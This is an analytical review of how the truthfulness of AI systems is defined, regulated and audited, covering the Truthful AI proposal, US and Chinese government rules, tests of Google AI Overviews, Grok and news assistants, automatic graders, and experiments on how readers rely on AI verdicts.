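*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for what AI systems assert and institutions to enforce it. It aims for a standard that outsiders could check. Banning only harmful falsehoods would require tracing the effects of each statement. Banning dishonesty, meaning statements a system doesn't believe, would require finding out what the system believes. It would also leave a loophole, since a system trained to believe convenient falsehoods could repeat them honestly.

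One proposed standard is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators first judge how likely a statement is to be false, using everything now known. They then judge negligence by comparison with other systems. For example, suppose an AI that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have been much more accurate about the same hats or would have said they didn't know. The standard rises as the systems used for comparison improve.

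This comparison works badly when systems share errors. If most chatbots had accepted bixonimania, they would all have passed, despite the obvious clues in the preprints. Evans and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which all the systems in a field have similar incentives and make similar false statements. They suggested that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, which would be expensive in many fields.

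Evans and colleagues also propose that evaluators split a statement into separate claims and judge each one in context. If a claim is ambiguous, evaluators would weight each meaning by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. If 90 percent of listeners think of height, the statement would score 0.9 out of 1. Evans and colleagues warn that measuring errors per claim would reward a system for padding its answers with obvious truths.

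Evaluators would penalise only overconfidence on questions they can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment. An AI could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This answers much of Uscinski and Butler's objection about disputed facts. The approach suits chatbots better than filters, though, because a filter that keeps or drops a document can't add a caveat.

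Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements afterwards. A certifier needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the developer will release the version it tested. Even then, its test conversations may not resemble real ones. Adjudicators work from real conversations, but they need records of what the AI said and someone to report it. Software would handle most complaints cheaply by predicting what a thorough investigation would conclude. Panels of experts or randomly chosen citizens would investigate a few cases in full.

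Evans and colleagues worried that political interests would capture the bodies that judge whether AI systems are truthful. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings then become precedents. The body might also use AI evaluators that it had itself approved as truthful, so early biased rulings could keep influencing decisions after the people who made them had left. As safeguards, they wanted evidence to count for more than precedent and AI systems to be free to contradict the adjudicators openly. They would treat a ban on expressing an opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign.

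They took some comfort that the standards would restrict only AI speech, but that is less reassuring when the AI is judging what a person wrote. Whoever decides when an AI may call a post false also influences which posts a platform labels, and perhaps which ones it deletes.

Evaluators also need to understand a topic at least as well as the AI system they judge. In 2021, a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. Evans and colleagues expected this to change, and in some fields it has. Evaluators in those fields must rely on other AI systems, which may make the same errors.

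In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell warn of "careless speech", meaning plausible answers with subtle errors, omissions or unwarranted confidence, whose harm accumulates over time. They propose giving developers a legal duty to reduce it. A standard limited to egregious falsehoods, where Evans and colleagues wanted to start, would miss much of this harm. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026), Asmolov questions whether sorting claims into true and false can deal with disinformation in highly polarised societies at all.

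### Governments as standard-setters

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, but the order allows exceptions for national security systems. Although the order demands neutrality, it begins by taking a side in a political dispute, since the text of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies.

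Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models was unworkable. He expected AI companies to change their models' output to suit the politics of the moment. The best defence of the order is that the government, like any customer, may specify what it buys, and companies remain free to sell other models to others. But a company that wants to sell one model to all its customers has a reason to build it to the government's specification.

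The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies are to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model, and to give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. These documents and complaints may expose a developer that deliberately slants its model, but they do not show how often the model is wrong.

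China's rules cover services offered to the public, not just government purchases. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion of state power and require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and make outputs more accurate. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

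This procedure is closer to a proper audit than the American guidance is, since it has a sample, a standard and a pass mark. Its weakness is the standard, because a model can fail the test by being accurate when the official account of an event conflicts with the evidence. An auditor could measure a system's agreement with the official answers very precisely and still learn little about whether its verdicts were true.

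Some governments have also adopted the language of fact-checking. Asmolov describes War on Fakes, a Russian state-backed project that endorses claims that fit the official story and dismisses others as manipulation. During the pandemic, another state-sponsored project, Coronafake, asked users to collect reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime pointed to protest images that had been altered with AI and concluded that the protests themselves were staged, which the alterations did not show.

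Russia also sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the older International Fact-Checking Network. A reader who judges fact-checkers by their credentials could easily confuse the two. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has said the Russian network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as evidence that the system works.

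The evidence on chatbots is stronger but still incomplete. Journalists who tested chatbots in early 2025 found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. Asmolov fears that as more countries build their own models, each will end up with fact-checking systems that contradict the others' on what is true.

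Asmolov proposes AI that shows people how accounts differ and separates verifiable claims from contested interpretations and underlying assumptions. He stresses that this does not make all claims equally valid, and that the idea is largely untested. It would help with a question like the senator's, where people dispute the meaning of the poll but not the poll itself. However, someone still has to decide which claims are verifiable and which are contested, and a government that denies a massacre would like the system to present the massacre as one of two interpretations.

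### One standard or several

Under a single standard, every labeller is tested on the same questions and graded against the same answers, so an auditor can tell which one makes fewer mistakes, and an operator can't choose the most lenient evaluator. A central body also gives people one place to take complaints and can fund long investigations that several small bodies can't. Readers then have only one institution to assess instead of many rival experts.

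When several bodies judge which claims are true, their disagreements expose mistakes, as disagreements between labellers do. Capturing one of them also does less damage than capturing a sole evaluator. Evans and colleagues lean towards having more than one evaluator while the institutions are new, but they point out that more evaluators also means more chances for someone to capture one.

If each of five independent bodies has a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is about 41 percent, but the chance that a majority is captured is under 1 percent. Several bodies are therefore safer than one if a system has to satisfy most of them, but more dangerous if the operator can choose which one to satisfy. Decentralised methods go further. Community Notes, for example, requires agreement among people with different viewpoints.

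The calculation assumes that the evaluators are independent. A government that can pressure one evaluator can usually pressure all the others in the country, and five evaluators with the same funder may be little better than one. Rival evaluators also need to judge some of the same claims and publish their verdicts, or nobody will notice when they disagree.

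## Tests of AI verdicts against reference answers and professional fact-checkers

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on questions with known answers, once in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It ran 4,326 searches, one for each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. In October, 85 percent of the overviews were right. By February, Google had moved the overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, and 91 percent were right, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times's report.

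Some of the errors began with poor evidence. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although Google linked to the Hall's own list of members, which includes him. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but the date of his death incorrectly. Oumi marked only the answer to the question, so a mistake in a surrounding detail does not lower the 91 percent figure.

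Oumi also checked whether the links supported the answers. Its software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited passages (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One language model compared the answer with SimpleQA's. Another, built by Oumi, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews this way, because it needed links that pointed to an exact passage. It marked 1,472 of them correct, and 842 of those, or 57 percent, contained at least one claim that the passages did not fully support.

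The Times reported that this share had risen from 37 to 56 percent between the two tests. Those numbers match the ones Webb gives for a comparison of just 158 searches, where they are shares of all the overviews, not just the correct ones. As shares of the correct ones, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the gain in accuracy on the same searches, from 89 to 94 percent, amounts to about eight answers.

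"Not fully supported" is also a strict standard here. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage that the link highlights, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could fail. It found a third of all claims unsupported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used the full content of the cited pages and found 11.0 percent of 98,020 claims unsupported. About 4 percent conflicted with the cited page, and the retrieved text did not address the other 7 percent. The study used different searches from Oumi's, which may explain part of the gap, but its figure is probably nearer to what a reader who opened the links would find. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical overviews, notes that users rarely check an overview against its sources.

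### Objections to the Oumi test

A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Readers of the Times article also objected that one AI system cannot be trusted to grade another.

Google's own corrected version of the question set, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), cuts the 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly to remove near-duplicates, balance the topics and respect the wishes of web publishers. At one stage, Google dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions while reconciling conflicting sources. Webb replies to Google that Gemini models score about the same on both sets, within roughly three points.

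That reply is weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 percent as the researchers removed questions with conflicting sources, and fell to 55.6 only when they made a final cut to leave stronger models room to improve. Errors in the answer key also matter more for a better system. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, they could account for a third of the errors of a system that scores 91 percent, but only a small share of the errors of a model that fails almost half the questions. If Google's objection is right, the true error rate could therefore be noticeably lower than 9 percent. Oumi could find out by having people recheck the 137 overviews it marked wrong, which would take a few days.

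The objection to the AI grader has less force on correctness, because the grader did not need to know the fact itself. It had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the overview said the same thing. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder. Webb reports that people checked the support judgements on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. A sample that small cannot rule out an error rate several points higher, but the grader would have to be much worse to overturn the finding that unsupported claims are common.

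Google's strongest objection is that the test questions differ from real searches. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be difficult, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude each answered less than half of it correctly when it was released. Many real searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions. Others ask for advice or an explanation, where a wrong answer is harder to define and may be more common. The error rate on real searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9 percent.

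This seriously weakens the study's most widely repeated figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9 percent error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews fail on ordinary searches as often as on SimpleQA.

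The first assumption, that every Google search produces an AI overview, is wrong. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 percent of them. The share was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest. Trending searches are not typical of all searches, but if 13.7 percent held for all of them, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour. About 7 million of those would be wrong at a 9 percent error rate, fewer than a million at 1 percent, and about 16 million at 20 percent. Google could replace these estimates with a measurement by checking a random sample of the overviews it shows for errors. A sample of about 3,100 would measure an error rate near 9 percent to within one percentage point, but nobody outside the company can draw it.

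### Grok and the fact-checkers

SimpleQA includes reference answers, but for posts on a social network somebody has to produce them, and the people who do so may disagree. Users of X can tag its chatbot Grok, or the chatbot of the search company Perplexity, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1,555,275 of these requests in English between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?*, which cites the current version of their paper. Indicator reported that "is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in the six months after its integration into X.

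People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also found that users from both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, and that both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier work with professional fact-checkers and with crowds had found the same difference. Shared bias could explain this agreement, as Uscinski said of fact-checkers. The posts people question are also not a random sample of either party's posts.

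In this study, three hired fact-checkers assessed 188 posts and agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time. With 188 posts, the margin of error is around seven points, so the difference between the two figures is too small to be meaningful.

The earlier version used 100 posts, and its results were less favorable to the bots. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time, a gap the researchers called significant. Versions of Grok that they tested through an API did better than the bot on X. OpenAI and Google had complained that Full Fact's API tests were unfair to their products, but API tests can evidently also overstate how well a product performs.

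It would be a mistake to conclude that Grok is right 57.9 percent of the time. Suppose there are only two labels, each fact-checker is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 59.3 percent then means each fact-checker is right about 72 percent of the time. A system that was never wrong would agree with a given fact-checker on only 72 percent of posts. A system that agreed on 57.9 percent would be right about 68 percent of the time. If the fact-checkers share some errors, they are right less than 72 percent of the time, because shared errors also raise agreement.

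Real ratings usually have middle categories, and many disagreements are mild. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both judged and contradicted each other on 13.6 percent. On the remaining third, their ratings differed but did not contradict each other. Two fact-checkers who disagree about whether a post is false or only misleading may be relying on the same facts, much as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org were with the senator's poll.

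Researchers can handle such disagreement among fact-checkers in several ways, and each changes what "accuracy" means. They can score a system only on posts where all the fact-checkers agree, which gives a reliable figure only for the clear cases. They can use the majority view, which counts the majority side of a two-to-one split as correct. Or they can ask, as Renault and his colleagues did, whether the system differs from the fact-checkers more than they differ from one another. Their result supports the claim that Grok-3 was about as close to the fact-checkers as they were to one another, but it doesn't much help a reader who wants to know whether a particular post is true.

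The choice of reference also matters. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* compared the bots with Community Notes instead of fact-checkers and found that they judged true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that notes had called misleading. These disagreements could be errors by either the bots or the notes.

Research benchmarks have the same problem with their labels. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used language models to flag suspicious examples in existing fact-checking datasets, then reviewed those examples by hand. They put the corrected, unambiguous examples in one dataset and the ambiguous ones in another. This division seems sensible because an auditor can use the first set to count errors and the second to test whether a system expresses uncertainty. However, the models don't flag a wrong label that matches their own verdict,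 so the cleaned set may still contain mistakes that people and models share.

### Journalists marking answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test by journalists, which the EBU published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, meaning opinions the assistant had added to a source.

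They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. The 45 percent includes answers with problems other than accuracy. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had a significant problem with accuracy and 14 percent with context. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the others. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, for instance, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a video from a different news organisation.

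The share of answers with a significant issue depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 47 percent for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 40 percent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 9 percent for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the headline figure by ten percentage points.

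The sourcing results were probably worse than they would be in ordinary use, because each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they lose readers when an assistant summarises their work, and the EBU has pressed regulators to enforce the law on AI companies. But they know their own reporting better than anyone else, and they published detailed examples of the faults they found.

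The comparison over time may be the most useful result. The share of the BBC's own answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. The assistants now use new models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to their current error rates. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the test on a rolling basis.

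In July 2026 NPR, the American member of the group, ran a smaller test with NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", was about a historic site that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion.

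Unlike most such tests, NPR's compared the AI answers with ordinary search results. Chatbots let false stories pass unchallenged less often than the first page of links did. The AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo let them pass more often than the links did, although Google's debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed on most of them. The comparison favors the links, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page could therefore pass even if some of its links would mislead a reader.

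Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context. The first point is fair, but people who have just seen propaganda are the ones likely to ask about it. A bigger limitation is that all 15 stories were false. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly, so the test measures only false negatives, not how often chatbots reject true stories. In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected something real when it said footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

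### How automatic graders work

Journalists needed weeks to mark a few thousand answers. Developers who want to test every new model use automatic graders, and many follow the pattern of SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Bob Marley's home in Kingston is now a museum. It opened in 1986, five years after his death." SAFE would grade this as follows:

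1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, here that the home is a museum, that it opened in 1986 and that this was five years after Marley's death.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "it" with "the Bob Marley Museum".
3. It discards claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It writes Google searches for each remaining claim, reads the results and searches again if it needs more.
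5. It decides whether the results support the claim, and the program adds up the verdicts.

SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims and was more than 20 times cheaper. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. They did not examine claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, so this check did not measure how often both were wrong.

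Each step can go wrong. A careless split can separate a claim from the condition that makes it true, and a bad rewrite can attach it to the wrong person. The search is the weakest step for an audit, because the grader and the chatbot may read the same pages. In the spring of 2024, a grader that searched for bixonimania could have found the hoax preprints and marked the chatbots' answers as supported. Graders like Oumi's skip the search and compare each claim with the sources the answer cites. This tests whether the answer is faithful to its sources, which may themselves be wrong.

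Developers of newer graders adjust them until they match human experts. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, says in *Introducing NewsBench* that its AI judges reached 86 percent agreement with an expert consensus. It found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of chatbots' answers about the news. A grader with that level of agreement can noticeably distort an error rate. If the judges misjudged 14 percent of accurate answers and 14 percent of inaccurate ones, a measured rate of 30 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 22 percent. If they mostly missed errors, the true rate would be higher than 30 percent. Auditors who use such a grader should therefore publish how often it wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects answers, as well as how often it agrees with people.

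### Fact-checking benchmarks and languages

Benchmark results depend heavily on whether a model can look things up. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without search, as The Star reports, and the company said that AI Overviews did better because they draw on search results. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and other universities asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled, and evidence chosen by people may help them more than search does.

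That design has two weaknesses. Matching PolitiFact exactly means choosing between "half true" and "mostly true", a distinction its own staff may hesitate over. PolitiFact also publishes its ratings on the web, so a model may have seen some of them in training. A good score would then partly reflect memory of those ratings, which wouldn't help the model judge new claims.

Most of these tests are in English, although most of the demand may not be. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that most prompts were not in English. Renault and his colleagues counted only English requests. Quality can vary widely between languages. On FactNet, GPT-4o gave false answers about twice as often in the third tier of languages as in the first, though the gap may differ in current models.

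Language can also change the slant of an answer. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models asked about China's government and leaders replied more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom, and think state control of the media has influenced what the models say. An audit in English would miss this. But models can also find corrections written in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found him the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory, written in Turkish.

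The EBU found errors in all 14 languages it studied, but its figures don't reliably compare those languages because each broadcaster's journalists marked the answers in their own language. Stricter marking in one country would make the chatbots look worse there. To distinguish strict marking from worse answers, some bilingual journalists would have to mark answers in both of their languages.

### Unsettled claims, breaking news and readers

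SimpleQA Verified improved its benchmark partly by dropping questions on which sources conflicted. That is right for a benchmark that needs reference answers, but a high score is therefore little evidence of how a system handles disputed claims. For example, a chatbot that answers confidently about the effect of minimum wages on employment cannot lose marks for it on SimpleQA.

Breaking news is also difficult to test because establishing a reference answer takes time, and by then a chatbot can find the answer on the web. Full Fact avoided this problem by questioning the chatbots just before it published each fact-check. Most of the 39 major errors it recorded concerned images or videos. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT supplied a street name and the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted it.

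Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. That may explain some of the failures, but a chatbot that cannot see a picture should say so. NewsGuard's 2025 audit similarly found that chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news events and sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established newspapers for the real ones, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

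An accuracy score also does not measure what readers take from an answer. In NPR's test, a reply from Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. A more lenient grader might have, but either way the score would not show how many readers reached the sixth paragraph.

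In the earlier version of their paper, Renault and his colleagues did test readers, using a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in comparable studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Two bots with identical accuracy scores could therefore correct the beliefs of different people.

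## Experiments on people who read or review AI verdicts

Companies often answer complaints about wrong AI verdicts by saying that users can check for themselves, an argument that a court in Munich has rejected. The argument depends on people looking at the evidence and noticing when a verdict is wrong, and researchers have tested both assumptions.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT, could choose whether to see one, or saw a fact-check written by one of the researchers.

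ChatGPT 3.5 was much better at identifying false headlines than true ones. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three as true, four as false, and 13 as unsure.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. But belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. Its correct verdicts on the other false headlines did not significantly change belief in them.

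The comparison with human fact-checks is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it looks. The human fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline and said whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40. The experiment mostly shows that clear, correct fact-checks work better than vague or wrong ones, whoever writes them. The evidence for the two harmful effects is also thin, since one rests on only four headlines and the other on only two.

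### Newer models, similar readers

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers made some of the chatbots lean left and others right. The chatbots' verdicts were correct 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

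When the chatbot's verdicts were correct, trust in true headlines rose by about one point and trust in false headlines fell by about 0.8 points. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. The chatbot's political slant made little difference.

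These participants had better means of checking than most readers do, because the chatbot nearly always cited at least three sources and they could ask it as many questions as they liked. The experiment had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from answering the same question again. That would not explain why trust rose or fell with the verdict. Readers benefit from the newer model because it is right more often, but there is little sign that they catch its remaining errors.

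The two studies found different effects when a system reported that it couldn't determine whether a claim was true. In the newer one, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, but its effect on true headlines differed between the two experiments. Readers may take "unverifiable" as a warning and "it is possible that" as encouragement, so the wording of a verdict could matter as much as the uncertainty it expresses.

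### Explanations and evidence

A verdict usually comes with an explanation, which might help readers find mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some workers had no help. Others saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT based on those passages, or both. A final group saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

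People judged 74 percent of claims correctly with explanations and 73 percent with passages, compared with 59 percent without help. Reading an explanation took one minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half. Accuracy with the two kinds of help differs when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, as the table shows.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
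|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Showing the passages along with the explanation did not significantly improve on the explanation alone. ChatGPT was right about 78 percent of the claims, so people who read its explanations would have scored slightly higher by accepting every verdict.

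Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found the same weakness in a task closer to professional review. They gave 162 people answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. They made 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

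| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. With 30 percent of the answers wrong, the figures imply that people caught about 74 percent of the errors with the whole article, 81 percent with the paragraphs and only 40 percent with the explanation. The instructions may have lowered the last figure, because they told participants that a different AI would check each answer, when the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer.

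Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's decision without checking it enough. Irons and colleagues connect their result to older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information usually help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make people worse at noticing errors. The three paragraphs gave people only information, without the conclusion that the explanation supplied.

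### Who opens the sources

Evidence can help only people who look at it. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1 percent of their visits to pages with one, even though 88 percent of the overviews cited at least three sources, according to Pew Research Center, which ran the study.

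The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1 percent, because the researchers collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, and recorded at most three sources per overview. They would have missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that had since disappeared. Google disputed the study and said it had seen no significant drop in overall web traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. That claim addresses publishers' fear of losing visitors, but it doesn't show that readers check the overviews.

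Other figures look much higher because they count people instead of visits. In a usability study described in Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, 19 percent of mobile users and 7.4 percent of desktop users clicked a citation. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* cites data from the research firm GWI that half of daily AI search users click through to a cited source. Someone who searches 100 times a month could count as a person who clicks after opening one source and leaving the other 99 answers unchecked.

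People also clicked ordinary results less often when an overview was present, on 8 percent of visits compared with 15 percent. This may be because overviews appear for questions that need less reading, though the gap remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the search. A two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users provides better evidence. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports that overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites in that experiment. Xu and colleagues, apparently describing the same experiment, put the reduction at 38 percent and add that users were no more satisfied.

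If readers are equally likely to open a source whether an overview is right or wrong, they open one on about one in a hundred views of a wrong overview. If Google showed that overview 10,000 times, about 100 readers would open a source, and one of them might well notice the mistake. But the other 9,900 would not learn of it unless that reader reported it and Google acted.

People check the evidence behind AI verdicts far more when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two evidence documents in the same window as each AI verdict, and 64 percent of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that offered links to other sites, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked. The participants in the 2026 study were paid and had up to five minutes per claim, so ordinary readers would probably open fewer documents.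 Written explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83 percent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the groups that had one.

Even so, when the AI's verdict was wrong, participants chose to use it 36 percent of the time. They could have asked for more research instead, without having to prove the verdict wrong.

Source links can help even people who never click them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that a credible source's name may partly explain this effect. That is reassuring only when the source supports the answer, and the pages cited in AI Overviews do not always support the answers given.

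### Confidence scores and opposing arguments

A system could also warn readers by showing a certainty score with each verdict. Warren and colleagues tested this with scores set so that verdicts with high scores were no more likely to be correct than those with low ones. People still used 63 percent of the verdicts with high scores and 47 percent of those with low ones. A score can therefore reduce automation bias if it is lower for wrong verdicts, but people will also follow a score that is unrelated to accuracy. An auditor should check whether wrong verdicts get lower scores, as well as whether the verdicts are correct.

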